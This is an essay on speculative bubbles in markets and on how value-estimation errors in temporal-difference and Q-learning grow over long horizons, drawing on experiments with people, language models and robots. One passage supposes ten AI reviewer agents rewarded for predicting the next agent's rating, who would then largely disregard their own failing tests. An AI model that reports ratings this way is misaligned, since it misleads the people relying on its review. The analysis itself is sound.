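Werner's clearest real case of a speculative bubble is a set of put warrants that 18 Chinese companies issued in 2005 and 2006. The warrants gave their holders the right to sell shares at a fixed price, and a boom in share prices soon made them practically worthless. They still traded at relatively high prices, and some changed hands at more than 300 times the rate of shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Investors could not sell the warrants short, and the warrants expired within two years, which rules out a rational bubble. Werner is less convinced that shares in AI companies are now in a speculative bubble, because there is little evidence of a large group of pessimists.

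*Diagnostic Bubbles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) shows that speculation can also inflate prices without a ban on short selling. In the model, traders receive private signals about an asset's final payoff and overweight recent news. If they plan to hold the asset to the end, prices can overshoot after good news but remain tied to the payoff. If they plan to sell next period, each trader overestimates the payoff and expects to sell to someone who will have heard even better news. Prices then rise much further, and collapse as the final date approaches and the chances to resell run out.

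With rational traders, the same model produces no overshooting, and the average price rises toward the payoff from below. In these models, resale therefore amplifies errors in traders' forecasts in either direction, whether they come from excessive reliance on public news, disagreement or overreaction.

### Laboratory markets with early exits

Economists can rarely change traders' horizons in real markets while keeping everything else the same, but in experiments they can do so by choosing when traders leave. Hirota and Sunder (2007), in *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, ran some sessions in which investors collected dividends until the asset matured, and others in which investors left early and received the market price instead.

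Prices converged to fundamental value when investors stayed to the end, because they could reason backward from the final dividend. When investors left early, prices were no longer tied to that dividend and could settle at many different levels. These investors tended to form expectations about later prices without working back from the dividends. In terms of the corridor example, this is a loss of connection to the outcome rather than a consistent underweighting of it.

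*Asset Price Volatility and Investment Horizons* (Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra, 2022) used horizons of up to three periods and also found more volatility at shorter ones. *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?* (Evans, Hommes and colleagues, 2022) tested how many far-sighted participants a market needs. This larger experiment put 240 people in groups of ten and ran 63 markets lasting 20 to 60 periods.

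The asset was an imaginary chicken that laid a fixed number of eggs each period. Each period, disease had a 5% chance of killing all the chickens, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.95 and makes a chicken worth 19 times its eggs per period. Participants knew how many eggs a chicken laid, but the experimenters did not tell them what a chicken was worth. Participants only made forecasts, which a computer used to trade for them. Short-horizon forecasters predicted the next price, while long-horizon forecasters predicted the average price over the next ten periods.

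In the underlying model, if everyone makes the same forecast, the price's distance from fundamental value is ξ times the forecast's distance from it. The values of ξ below are calculated from Evans and colleagues' formula. A market counts as converging if its price was heading for a level significantly closer to fundamental value than where it started.

| Long-horizon forecasters | ξ | Markets that converged |
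|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | Fewer than half |
| 30% | 0.86 | Fewer than two-thirds |
| 50% | 0.82 | Most |
| All | 0.75 | All but one |

If everyone in an all-short market predicts a price 100 above fundamental value, the price will be 95 above it. Their forecasts are off by only 5, so they have little reason to change them. In an all-long market, the price would be 75 above fundamental value, and the error of 25 would push them to correct their forecasts.

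In markets with only short-horizon forecasters, some bubbles reached several times fundamental value. Prices became significantly more accurate and less volatile when the share of long-horizon forecasters rose from zero to 30%, and again when it rose to 50%. Replacing the remaining short-horizon forecasters made no significant difference. The 50% threshold is uncertain because each condition had only six groups, and several markets played by the same group are not independent evidence. The difference between markets with only short-horizon forecasters and those with only long-horizon forecasters is much clearer.

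Experience did not help, and bubbles sometimes appeared only after a group had played several markets. A group's opening prices also tended to follow prices from the end of its previous market (correlation 0.66), even though the experimenters had changed the number of eggs and therefore the correct price.

Disagreement had the opposite effect here from the one in Harrison and Kreps's model. In groups with equal numbers of each type, long-horizon participants' forecasts were almost three times as spread out as short-horizon participants' forecasts. Evans and colleagues argue that this variety stopped people from all following the same price trend. They also show that prices converge at any horizon if forecasters move their forecasts part of the way toward the latest price. To reproduce one of the bubbles, they simulated forecasters who expected the next price change to be 30% of the last one.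 A short horizon made these markets fragile, and trend-following then turned small errors into bubbles.

### Language models as traders

Economists have begun to repeat such experiments with language models in place of people. In 2025 Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues put several models into a trading game that often produces bubbles among human players. The models mostly priced the asset near its fundamental value and produced only weak bubbles. The same year, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Marco Pangallo and Cars Hommes tested models in forecasting markets similar to the chicken experiment. Models with a short memory of past prices departed from rational forecasts in some of the same ways as people.

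In both experiments the models behaved more alike than human participants do. Traders who share the same beliefs have little reason to pay a resale premium, which may be part of why bubbles were weak in the trading game. But similar traders can also make the same mistake together, and agreement on a trend destabilised the chicken markets. Both experiments used models that are now far behind the best ones. Neither compared traders who leave early with traders who wait for the payoff, so they provide little evidence about long horizons.

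### Which learning systems face a beauty contest

An ordinary TD learner has no other traders to forecast and no more optimistic buyer to sell to. The closest equivalent to a resale premium is the overestimation in Q-learning, which arises because the learner takes the highest of its own noisy value estimates.

A single learner can still lose early knowledge, much as the traders in Allen and colleagues' model do. Suppose an agent sees a clue at the start of an episode that reveals whether the final reward will be 1 or 0. The two rewards are equally likely, and there is no discounting. At each step, the clue has a 10% chance of permanently disappearing from the agent's description of its situation.

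A Monte Carlo learner compares the clue directly with the outcome and values the starting state at 1 after a good clue and 0 after a bad one. TD(0) values the starting state by the estimated value of the next state, where the clue may already be gone. A state without the clue is worth 0.5 on average. With a 0.9 chance of remembering the clue at each of the ten steps between it and the last state, the clue's effect on the first estimate is weighted by 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. TD(0) settles at 0.67 after a good clue and 0.33 after a bad one. This is the traders' formula with the chance of remembering in place of B/(A + B). The estimates are right on average but respond too weakly to the distant outcome, and further training will not correct them. The error disappears if the clue stays in the state description.

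The slow correction in the chicken markets also has a counterpart in TD learning. When all the forecasters look one step ahead, ξ equals the discount factor and plays the same role as γ in a TD learner. If market forecasters move halfway toward the latest price each round, their error takes about 27 rounds to halve when ξ is 0.95, but only about 5 when it is 0.75. A TD learner with γ = 0.95 that moves every estimate halfway toward its target also needs about 27 rounds to halve an error that all its estimates share. But the basic TD update does not extrapolate trends, so the comparison is a reason to expect slow learning, not bubbles.

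A true beauty contest requires several valuers with different information, each rewarded for agreeing with a later valuer rather than for predicting the outcome. An organisation could build one by accident. Suppose ten AI agents review a software project in turn. They all read the same summary, and each also runs private tests. The last agent is rewarded based on whether the project eventually works, while each of the others is rewarded for predicting the next agent's rating.

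If the summary and each set of tests are equally precise, the first agent should give its tests a weight of 1/2 to estimate whether the project will work, but a weight of about 0.001 to maximise its reward. A misleading summary would then determine the early ratings even if every agent's tests had found problems. Better training would not help, since each agent would already be maximising its reward.

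The contest ends if each agent passes on all its evidence. The next agent then knows everything the previous one knew, so the previous agent's best prediction of the next agent's rating is its own estimate of the outcome. The contest also ends if every agent's reward depends on the outcome itself. In many teams of AI agents, the members share a single final reward, so they have no reason to outguess each other, however much their information differs.

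The resale premium requires lasting disagreement in a system where the highest valuation wins. It could arise if sub-agents with different beliefs bid for control of a task, the winner could later resell that control, and those who thought the bids too high could not bet against them. Such a system would tend to overvalue tasks, including those with distant payoffs.

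## Investors modelled as reinforcement learners

A single learning algorithm has no other traders to disagree with, so if it neglects the future as markets supposedly do, the learning itself must be the cause. Economists have built several model markets whose investors learn from past prices or by trial and error, so we can check whether learning alone produces the mispricing. Most of these models are meant to reproduce human behaviour or illustrate a mechanism, so a good fit shows that a way of learning could explain what people do, but not that an algorithm trained on another task will do the same.

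### Learning price growth from past prices

In the 2016 model by Adam and colleagues, investors know how dividends behave but not how the market sets prices, so they estimate price growth from past price growth. The mechanism is easiest to see if investors are indifferent to risk and expect the quarterly dividend to stay at D. Let β be the factor by which they expect the price to grow each quarter. The one-step pricing rule is then

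P = δ(D + βP), which gives P = δD/(1 − δβ)

With δ = 0.99 and no expected growth (β = 1), the price is 99 times the dividend, which is the fundamental value. If investors expect growth of just 0.2% a quarter, the price is 123 times the dividend.

After each quarter, investors correct their forecast by a fraction a of its error:

β ← β + a[P(t)/P(t−1) − β]

This has the same form as a TD update. In most versions Adam and colleagues fitted to American data, a is about 0.007, so investors barely react to any single quarter.

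Even such small corrections can start a boom. Suppose the dividend rises permanently by 10%. The price correctly rises by 10% at once. Investors then raise their growth forecast by 0.07 percentage points, which pushes the price up another 7.4% in the next quarter without any further news. That increase raises the forecast again, and the price rises another 5.8% in the following quarter.

With these numbers, the boom lasts three and a half years and takes the price to 44% above fundamental value. It ends because a steady forecast, however high, supports only a steady price. As the forecast levels off, actual growth drops below it, investors revise it downward, and the price begins to fall. The falling price leads investors to lower their forecasts further, which can push the price below fundamental value. Prices therefore swing around fundamental value because investors overreact, not because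 they neglect the long term.

Adam and colleagues chose the model's four free parameters to match American data from 1927 to 2012, with moderate risk aversion.

| Quarterly figures | US data | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Average price-dividend ratio | 123.9 | 122.5 |
| Standard deviation of the ratio | 62.4 | 67.6 |
| Correlation of the ratio with its previous value | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation of share returns | 11.4% | 10.9% |
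| Fraction of variation in five-year excess returns that the ratio predicts | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Average share return | 2.25% | 1.27% |
| Average bond return | 0.15% | 0.39% |

In the model, the price-dividend ratio would be constant if the investors knew how prices form, so all of its movement comes from learning. The model explains less than half of the gap between share and bond returns.

This version generates enough volatility, but a joint test of the figures, which is stricter than matching them one at a time, firmly rejects it. Another version passes the joint test at the 5% level once Adam and colleagues leave out the bond return, but its share returns have a standard deviation of only 5.1%, less than half the real figure.

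The result also depends on what investors learn about. If they estimate the usual relationship between prices and dividends, instead of the growth rate of prices, volatility falls well below the level seen in real markets. That version is closer to a TD learner, which does not extrapolate trends, and is almost the same as one whose value function has the dividend as its only feature. This counts against the idea that markets and TD learners share a cause of mispricing, because the booms come from extrapolating growth.

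Resale still matters in the model, even though the investors are all identical and never trade. Each investor thinks she may at some point sell as much as she is allowed to, or buy as much as she can. Without that expectation, applying the one-step rule repeatedly would bring the price back to the discounted sum of dividends.

Other models produce excess volatility without resale. In *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025), a share lasts for one period and pays a single dividend, so its value doesn't depend on a later price. Investors forecast the dividend from many predictors, with too little data to estimate the effect of each. Their forecasts pick up noise, and prices move more than dividends justify, even though the investors are rational and indifferent to risk. *Experiences, Expectations, and Asset Prices* (Nagel, 2026) traces cycles in share prices to people who learn about companies'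 long-run growth from their own experience. Learners can therefore cause excess volatility by estimating from limited data, whether or not they bootstrap.

### A long memory is not a long horizon

In *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior*, Barberis and Jin (2026) model investors as using a reinforcement learning algorithm. They borrow from psychology the idea that people combine two systems. A *model-free* system learns the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, without a model of how the world works. A *model-based* system estimates how likely different outcomes are and uses those probabilities to calculate the value of each action.

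Each year, an investor puts 0%, 10%, 20% or some other multiple of 10% of her money into shares and keeps the rest in a safe asset. Her model-free system uses Q-learning:

Q(x) ← Q(x) + a[r + γ max Q − Q(x)]

Q(x) is the estimated value of allocation x, r is the logarithm of the investor's portfolio return, and max Q is the highest of her current estimates. Her model-based system keeps a list of past market returns. It assigns probability a to the newest one and scales down the probabilities of the others.

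Both systems lead investors to hold more shares after a good year. The model-based system does so because good returns now look more likely. The model-free system does not predict market returns, but it reinforces choices that were rewarded. If the market rises by 20%, an investor with 80% in shares earns 16%, and one with 20% in shares earns 4%. Both become more likely to repeat their choice, but the larger reward reinforces the high allocation more strongly, so the average amount in shares across many investors goes up.

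Past returns also lose their influence much more slowly in the model-free system. Barberis and Jin simulated 300,000 investors under each of 75 combinations of settings for each system. On average, the influence of a past return faded at a rate of 0.07 a year in the model-free system and 0.79 in the model-based one. At those rates, a return loses half its influence in about ten years and less than one year, respectively.

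The difference arises because the model-based system updates its estimates for all allocations after every new return, while the model-free system mainly updates its estimate for the allocation the investor has just tried. If she last put 70% into shares ten years ago, her model-free estimate for 70% still reflects the returns from that time.

This long memory is separate from far-sightedness. Memory depends on the step size and how often the investor returns to an allocation, while the weight she gives to later rewards depends on γ. Barberis and Jin's proof that the model-free system forgets more slowly covers a simplified case with γ = 0, where the investor cares only about next year's return.

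In that case she holds either shares or cash, and if the market has been flat, she chooses shares half the time. With a step size of 0.5, a k-year-old return's influence is proportional to 0.75ᵏ in the model-free system and 0.5ᵏ in the model-based one. A ten-year-old return then has 5.6% and 0.1% of the newest return's influence, respectively. An investor who cares only about the next year can therefore still be acting on a crash from many years earlier.

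The full model sets γ at 0.97, which corresponds to an average horizon of 33 years. But the market's returns are independent from year to year, so the best allocation is the same for any γ, and an investor gains nothing by looking further ahead.

Combining the two systems does explain a puzzle about real investors. Their survey answers about what they expect from the market depend mostly on the last year or two, but the amounts they hold in shares also reflect returns from much longer ago. On this account, only the model-based system can produce the survey answers, while both systems influence the holdings. The best fit to such data gives the model-free system 62% of the weight. A well-known laboratory experiment gave about 60%, although some psychologists think its participants were switching between different models of the task.

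Investors' demand has no effect on returns in this model, so it can explain who buys shares but not how the market prices them.

### A Q-learner among rational investors

Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), in *Trading against Algorithms*, let demand move the price. One large Q-learner trades with rational investors who know how it works and take account of what it will do next. The Q-learner keeps an estimate for buying, Q_B, and another for selling, Q_S. If a share returns R, a seller would have earned −R, so the Q-learner can update both estimates every period:

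Q_B ← Q_B + a[R + γ max Q − Q_B]

Q_S ← Q_S + a[−R + γ max Q − Q_S]

Its demand depends only on the difference between the two estimates, Q = Q_B − Q_S. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

Q ← (1 − a)Q + 2aR

The term for later value, γ max Q, appears in both lines and cancels. This leaves a weighted sum of past returns, so this trader follows recent trends, and neither its discount factor nor its later valuations affect its trades. Although its update rule bootstraps, any mispricing it causes is therefore not evidence about bootstrapping.

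It does make prices more volatile. Good dividend news raises the price, the resulting return raises Q, the Q-learner buys, and the price rises further. If each round adds a fraction x of the previous increase, the total effect is

1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x)

times the original one. Here x is 2a multiplied by the effect of Q on the price. At x = 0.2, price movements are 25% larger than they would be without the Q-learner, and at x = 0.5 they are twice as large. The amplification is strongest when Q is near zero, because the Q-learner is then undecided and its demand responds most to news. Returns also tend to reverse later. Without the Q-learner, volatility would be constant and nobody could predict returns from past prices.

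Rational investors do not eliminate these effects, because betting against the Q-learner is risky. But the Q-learner raises the price when it buys and lowers it when it sells, so the effects go in both directions. Higher volatility isn't necessarily harmful. If the rational investors have other risks to hedge, the Q-learner can profit by taking the other side of their trades and still leave them better off on average.

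Q-learners can also react too weakly. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated reinforcement learning traders with private information and found that the traders learned to trade less aggressively than competitive traders would, which makes prices less informative. One cause is a bias they call over-pruning, in which a trader drops an order size after an unlucky loss and so never discovers that it was a good choice.

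*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) isolated the bias by testing a Q-learner with no rivals. The learner's orders were still too small at γ = 0, but the shortfall shrank as γ rose. It disappeared when the learner also updated its estimates for the orders it had not placed. Trial-and-error learning can therefore produce prices that reflect too little of what traders know, but in this case giving more weight to later valuations reduced the error.

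### Accepting a good only to trade it on

*Contrasting temporal difference and opportunity cost reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Nioche and colleagues, 2018) compared TD learning with a rival account of how people learn to speculate, using an experiment on the origins of money. Each of the 53 participants traded for 200 rounds in a separate economy of computer-controlled agents.

Participants and agents traded three goods, and nobody could hold more than one at a time. A participant earned 100 points by consuming good 1 and then received a unit of good 2. The agents who produced good 1 wanted good 3, so holding good 3 made good 1 easier to get, but good 3 cost the most to store. Swapping good 2 for good 3 was therefore speculation, because it raised storage costs immediately and paid off only through a later trade. Lefebvre and colleagues set the costs so that participants should always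 accept the swap.

They accepted it only 39% of the time. Some learned to speculate, and their acceptance rate rose from 43% at the first opportunity to 86% at the last. Among the rest, it fell from 34% to 9%.

In the TD account, a participant first has to try good 3 despite its cost. If she then trades it for good 1, the reward raises the value she assigns to accepting good 3. The rival account uses *opportunity cost*, the benefit a person misses by not choosing something else. When a participant fails to trade good 2 for good 1, she lowers her estimate of good 2 by what she could have expected with good 3. This model does not require a lucky first attempt with good 3, and it ignores future rewards altogether (γ = 0).

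| Fraction of swaps accepted | Observed | TD | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Those who mostly speculated | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Those who mostly did not | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Both models have three adjustable parameters. In a statistical comparison on the choices that involved speculation, the opportunity-cost model had a probability of 0.78 and TD 0.22. Over all choices, the probabilities were 0.63 and 0.37. The comparison is not quite even, because the opportunity-cost model has a distinction built into it between rounds in which a participant chooses what to hold and rounds in which she tries to consume. Lefebvre and colleagues think people may use both kinds of learning.

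The participants who kept refusing good 3 gave up a later reward to save a small immediate cost, which is a mild form of neglect. But they did so because they speculated too little, whereas the argument for neglect is that speculation causes it.

The reward in this experiment could be as little as one trade away, so the experiment provides little evidence about long horizons. Market models with more advanced learners can have the same limitation. The neural-network traders in *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) learn in a realistic market for ten American shares, where their own orders move prices, but each solves a one-period problem. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) recommends reinforcement learning, including TD, as a research direction for modelling people who don't know how market prices behave, but does not yet offer a working model.

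## How errors in temporal-difference learning grow with distance from the reward

Models of investors provide little information about rewards thousands of steps away, but researchers have trained TD learners on tasks of that length. The learners' value estimates become less accurate as the distance from the reward grows, even when the objective does not discount the reward.

### How small errors add up

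A learner that stores its value estimates in a table can eventually correct every entry. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared parameters, so changing one also changes others, and the network rarely matches all its targets exactly. The error in each state's estimate then carries into the target for the preceding state.

Suppose a goal is 1,000 steps away, each step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The correct values run from −1 next to the goal to −1,000 at the start. If the network sets every estimate 0.1 above its target, the estimate next to the goal is −0.9. The state before it has a target of −1.9 and an estimate of −1.8. At the start, the estimate is −900, an error of 100.

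The *TD error* is the gap between an estimate and its own target, and it is only 0.1 everywhere in this example. The *Q error* is the gap between an estimate and the correct value, where Q is the value of taking a particular action in a state. A learner can calculate its TD error during training, but calculating its Q error would require knowing the correct values. Training can therefore look almost finished while the estimates for states far from the reward are badly wrong.

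Independent errors of +0.1 or −0.1 over 1,000 steps partly cancel and typically add up to about 3 instead of 100. Song, Park and Lee (2026), in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, derive a limit for the discounted case. If each update adds random noise with an average of zero and a variance of at most σ², the expected squared error eventually stays below

σ²/(1 − γ²)

The square root of this limit can be compared with Fujimoto and colleagues' factor of 1/(1 − γ), which applies in full when the errors all have the same sign.

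| γ | Limit with random errors | Limit with errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 times the one-step error | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 7.1 times | 100 times |
| 0.999 | 22 times | 1,000 times |

Long horizons are therefore much more dangerous when the errors are biased in one direction. Q-learning can create such a bias when it picks the best next action, a step that the derivation for random errors leaves out.

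### The combination lock

In most long tasks the correct values are unknown, so researchers can't measure the Q error. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) built a task with known correct values. Their combination lock is a line of states, each with two possible actions. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the last state. The states are in a random order and the network receives only a binary code for each, so it has to memorise the right action in every state.

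They trained two versions of DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network for its estimates. The first used ordinary 1-step targets, and the second added up 64 actual rewards before relying on an estimate. In a lock with 4,096 states, information about the goal reaches the first state through about 4,096 successive estimates in the 1-step version, but only about 64 in the other. Both versions had the same correct values to learn and trained on data that covered the states and actions evenly.

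As Park and colleagues lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 states, the 1-step learner's success rate fell faster than the 64-step learner's. The two had similar TD errors, but the 1-step learner had much larger Q errors. Its Q errors also grew with distance from the goal within a single episode.

Discounting cannot explain these errors, because γ was 1 and a cost 4,000 steps away counted as much as the next one. Poor exploration cannot explain them either, since the learners did not have to find the right actions for themselves. Slow propagation, which delayed the TD learner in the ten-state chain, is harder to rule out. The learners took their targets from an older copy of the network that moved 0.5% of the way toward the current one at each update, so the copy was about 200 updates old on average. At that rate, information about the goal would need about 820,000 updates to pass through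 4,096 states, and training lasted for 5 million updates. This delay is too short to explain the errors, though the network may also have been slow to fit each new target.

Park and colleagues tried larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the copy, but these helped little or not at all. They acknowledge that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still succeed. But the 64-step learner did far better with the original network.

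The lock also shows how such errors can make an agent choose the wrong action. At the first state of the longest lock, the right action leads to the goal in about 4,095 steps, and the wrong one wastes a single step. The learner has to detect a difference of 1 between two values of about −4,095. Near the goal, a wrong action loses thousands of steps of progress, so the difference is easy to detect. The Q errors are therefore largest far from the goal, where the values of the two actions differ least.

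### A billion steps of robot data

Park and colleagues then moved to OGBench, a set of simulated robot tasks. A humanoid had to walk through a giant maze, and a robot arm had to solve two versions of the button puzzle Lights Out or move eight cubes into place. The learners trained *offline*, so they learned from recorded behaviour and could not try actions of their own. The recordings contained up to one billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Simple scripts generated them by making the robots walk to random places, press random buttons or move random cubes.

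To make conditions as favourable as they could, the researchers gave the learners exact positions instead of camera images and removed test goals that might require behaviour unlike that in the recordings. The discount factor was 0.999, so a goal 1,000 steps away kept 37% of its weight.

None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, and none ever completed the eight-cube task. They generally improved with more data when there were only two cubes or 16 buttons. Making the network up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not come close to solving the hardest one. Longer training and larger batches helped in the maze but not on the other three.

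Using fewer bootstrapped estimates helped much more. The table gives success rates with one billion recorded steps. The first two rows use the same algorithm and network and differ only in whether the critic's targets contain one actual reward or many (25 for the puzzles and 50 for the cubes).

| Method | Puzzle, 20 buttons | Puzzle, 24 buttons | Eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-step critic | 16% | 16% | 0% |
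| n-step critic | 71% | 36% | 0% |
| Imitation with subgoals, no critic | 5% | 4% | 27% |
| n-step critic with subgoals | 96% | 71% | 21% |

The 1-step learner scored 16% on the smaller puzzle because it reached one of the five test goals 79% of the time and never reached the other four. With 25-step targets, success on the five goals ranged from 52% to 96%. In the maze, after one million training updates, the 1-step learner reached its goals 5% of the time and the 50-step learner 82%.

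The methods in the last two rows use a *hierarchy*, in which an upper policy picks a subgoal some steps ahead and a lower policy picks the actions to reach it. In SHARSA, the method in the last row, the upper policy proposes 32 subgoals that resemble the recordings, and the critic selects the one with the highest value.

The cube results suggest that the critic doesn't cause every failure. Longer targets alone made no difference there, and a method with no value function had the highest success rate. Park and colleagues suggest that the right action for a distant goal can depend on the situation in too complicated a way for a single policy to learn, even with perfect values. More data did not always help either. SHARSA moved the cubes successfully 36% of the time with 100 million steps of data but 21% of the time with a billion.

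*Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a post by one of the study's authors, adds that n-step targets and hierarchies mostly reduce the problem by a constant factor. With a 50-step target, a 5,000-step task needs a chain of 100 estimates, but a 50,000-step task still needs 1,000.

### Checking estimates against longer recordings

Very long targets can undervalue good moves. Suppose the agent made a good first move in a recording and then wandered for 30 steps. A 64-step target counts those wasted steps against the first move, even though the current policy would go straight to the goal.

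*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) reports this trade-off in the same giant maze. The average success rate was 0% with 1-step targets, 38.4% with 4-step targets and 6.1% with 64-step targets. Park and colleagues obtained 82% with 50 steps, but Abraham and colleagues trained a separate learner for each goal, with a different kind of policy and a lower discount factor, so the best number of steps evidently depends on the rest of the system.

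Long-horizon Q-learning keeps the 1-step targets and uses longer recordings to find contradictions between its value estimates. It relies on the fact that acting as well as possible from now on is, on average, at least as good as following the recorded actions for a while and acting well afterward. Suppose the learner values one state at −60 and a later state at −30, and the recording gets from the first to the second in ten steps with a total reward of −10. If the later estimate is right, the first state must be worth at least −40. Training raises the first estimate and lowers the second until they no longer conflict. If the recorded route is poor, there may be no contradiction, and the method then leaves the estimates alone.

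With recordings of 64 steps, the method raised the average success rate in the maze to 75.7%, ranging from 31% to 99% across the five goals. On other tasks, it lengthened each update by only about 5% on average. The rule holds on average but not for every recording, so when outcomes depend on chance, a lucky run can push an estimate too high. In tests with random noise added to the robots' actions, the method still matched or beat 1-step TD.

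Another approach is *action chunking*, in which the critic values a whole sequence of actions at once. A critic that values five actions together needs a fifth as many bootstrapped estimates. But it values the sequence as if the agent will carry it out without reacting to what happens. If a reward of 1 is behind one of two doors, and a light shows which one after the first step, an agent that can react can always get the reward. An agent that must commit beforehand gets it only half the time, so a correct chunked critic values the situation at 0.5 instead of 1.

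Song and colleagues therefore trained a chunked critic alongside an ordinary one and pulled the ordinary critic's estimates toward it. A setting β controls the strength of the pull. Their limit on the squared error has two main terms:

σ²/[(1 + β)² − γ²] + β²d²/(1 + β − γ)²

Here d is the distance between the chunked critic's values and the correct ones. The first term is the accumulated noise, the second is the error from the chunked critic, and a third covers the interaction between the two. At γ = 0.99, raising β from 0 to 0.01 halves the first term from 50σ² to 25σ², while the second rises from 0 to d²/4. So even a light pull removes much of the accumulated noise, but it is worthwhile only if the chunked critic is reasonably accurate.

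The experiments followed the same pattern. The table shows average success rates on six groups of robot-arm tasks and three groups of mazes.

| Critic | Robot arm | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1-step | 38% | 49% |
| n-step | 35% | 24% |
| Chunked | 57% | 8% |
| 1-step, pulled toward chunked | 76% | 35% |

Walking requires constant adjustment, which a fixed sequence of actions does not allow. Song and colleagues think the chunked policy learned poorly in the mazes, which made its critic unreliable and harmed the ordinary critic too.

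### Learning short distances first

The methods above still build long-range values along a chain, while Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, build them as a tree. Their learner repeatedly halves a recorded route until the pieces are single steps. It learns the lengths of the shortest pieces first, then adds the lengths of neighbouring pieces. The method also looks for shorter routes by combining different recordings.

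For a route of 2,048 steps, a TD learner with 64-step targets needs 31 successive bootstrapped estimates. The tree needs 5 if it also learns distances of up to 64 steps directly. Jeon and Lee tested whether this difference matters in a version of Park and colleagues' combination lock in which the learner estimates the distance between any two states. They measured the average error for pairs of states at least half the lock's length apart.

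In the longest lock, with 2,048 states, the TD learner with 64-step targets was wrong by 9.1 steps on average, which is less than 1% of the average correct distance between the pairs, about 1,365 steps. That would be accurate enough for most purposes, but an error of this size can still hide which of two neighbouring states is closer to the goal. The tree method's error stayed roughly flat as the lock grew, and was 1.8 steps at 1,024 states. The test did not include a 1-step learner.

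The order of learning mattered as much as the shape of the tree. When Jeon and Lee kept the same splitting rule but trained on long and short pieces in random order, the error at 2,048 states was again 9.1 steps. They point out that the tree and the chain have the same kind of worst-case error in theory, because a long distance depends on the same short pieces in both. They attribute the practical advantage to learning long distances from short ones that are already fairly accurate.

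Their robot experiments also include a Monte Carlo learner.

| Method | Giant maze | Puzzle, 24 buttons | Four cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-step TD | 3% | 13% | 20% |
| n-step TD | 78% | 53% | 21% |
| Monte Carlo | 79% | 37% | 1% |
| Tree method | 93% | 87% | 37% |

Removing 1-step bootstrapping raised success in the maze from 3% to 79%, which is some of the clearest evidence against using it over long distances. But the Monte Carlo learner almost always failed with four cubes. Its values measure how well the recorded behaviour did, and that behaviour moved cubes at random. TD, by contrast, can combine the useful parts of different recordings into a route that nobody recorded. The tree method is also limited, because adding up the pieces of a route is exact only when actions have predictable results.

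### Why picking the highest estimate causes overestimation

Q-learning computes its target using the highest of its value estimates for the next actions. An action is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error happens to be positive, so the target tends to be too high even when each estimate is right on average. Hado van Hasselt described this bias in 2010 and proposed *double Q-learning* as a remedy.

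Suppose that action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0, and that each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal chances. The estimate for A is then 2 or 0, and the estimate for B is 1 or −1. Over the four equally likely combinations, the highest estimate is 2, 2, 1 or 0, which averages 1.25. Picking the highest estimate therefore overstates the value of the best action by 0.25 on average, even though the errors in each estimate average zero. If each earlier state adds fresh errors of the same kind, the overestimate grows by another 0.25 per step and reaches 25 after 100 steps without discounting.

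Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates with separate errors. The first set chooses the action, and the second supplies its value. In the example, the first set chooses A in three of the four cases, so the second set's value averages 0.75, which is as far below the correct value as the ordinary method's average was above it. If A and B were equally good, double Q-learning would be right on average. It removes the upward bias, but its estimate can be too low when noise in the first set leads it to choose a worse action.

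Park and colleagues used this remedy, double Q-learning, in the combination lock, and long-range errors still occurred. In Jeon and Lee's experiments, some learners estimated a long distance by way of a randomly chosen point on the route. All points on the route were equally good, so a training rule that favoured the more optimistic estimates could only favour errors. Replacing it with a neutral rule reduced the long-range error in the lock but did not consistently raise success rates on the robot tasks.

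Q-learning has an upward bias similar to the one in Harrison and Kreps's market, because both use one round's highest valuation as an input to the next. But an optimistic buyer in the market actually pays the high price, while a Q-learner that tries an overvalued action receives only the true reward and can correct its estimate. An offline learner cannot try the action, so its overestimates can persist and spread.

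The causes also differ. More accurate estimates would reduce the overestimate in Q-learning, but the resale premium would exist even if every group calculated perfectly.

### Do the errors have a consistent direction?

These studies are good evidence that errors grow with distance, but most did not record whether the estimates were too high or too low.

| Study | What it measured or derived | Direction |
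|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Size of the Q error in the combination lock | Not reported |
| Jeon and Lee | Absolute error in distances in the lock | Not reported |
| Song and colleagues | Limit on the squared error from random noise | None implied |
| Abraham and colleagues | Average estimate in the giant maze | Too high in 14 of 15 runs with 1-step TD |

In Abraham and colleagues' maze, each step earns −1 or 0 and γ is 0.995, so every correct value lies between −200 and 0. In 14 of the 15 runs with 1-step TD, the average estimate rose above zero and later exceeded 900. With long-horizon Q-learning, the average stayed within the possible range. This is strong evidence that the 1-step TD learner overestimated values. The result may not hold for other learners, because Abraham and colleagues averaged two critics on these tasks instead of using the lower estimate, which is a common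 protection against overestimation.

Most of the errors known to push value estimates down come from the remedies. An n-step target is too low when the recorded actions were poor, a chunked critic undervalues situations where the agent needs to react, and double Q-learning can undervalue the best action.

As in the ten-state chain, a value that is too high can still reflect neglect. If every step carries a penalty of 1 and the estimates for distant states are still zero, they are too high because the learner has ignored most of the penalties on a long route. But neglect cannot explain the estimates above 900 in the maze. A learner that ignored every future penalty would value each state at zero, so these estimates no longer reflected the rewards at all.

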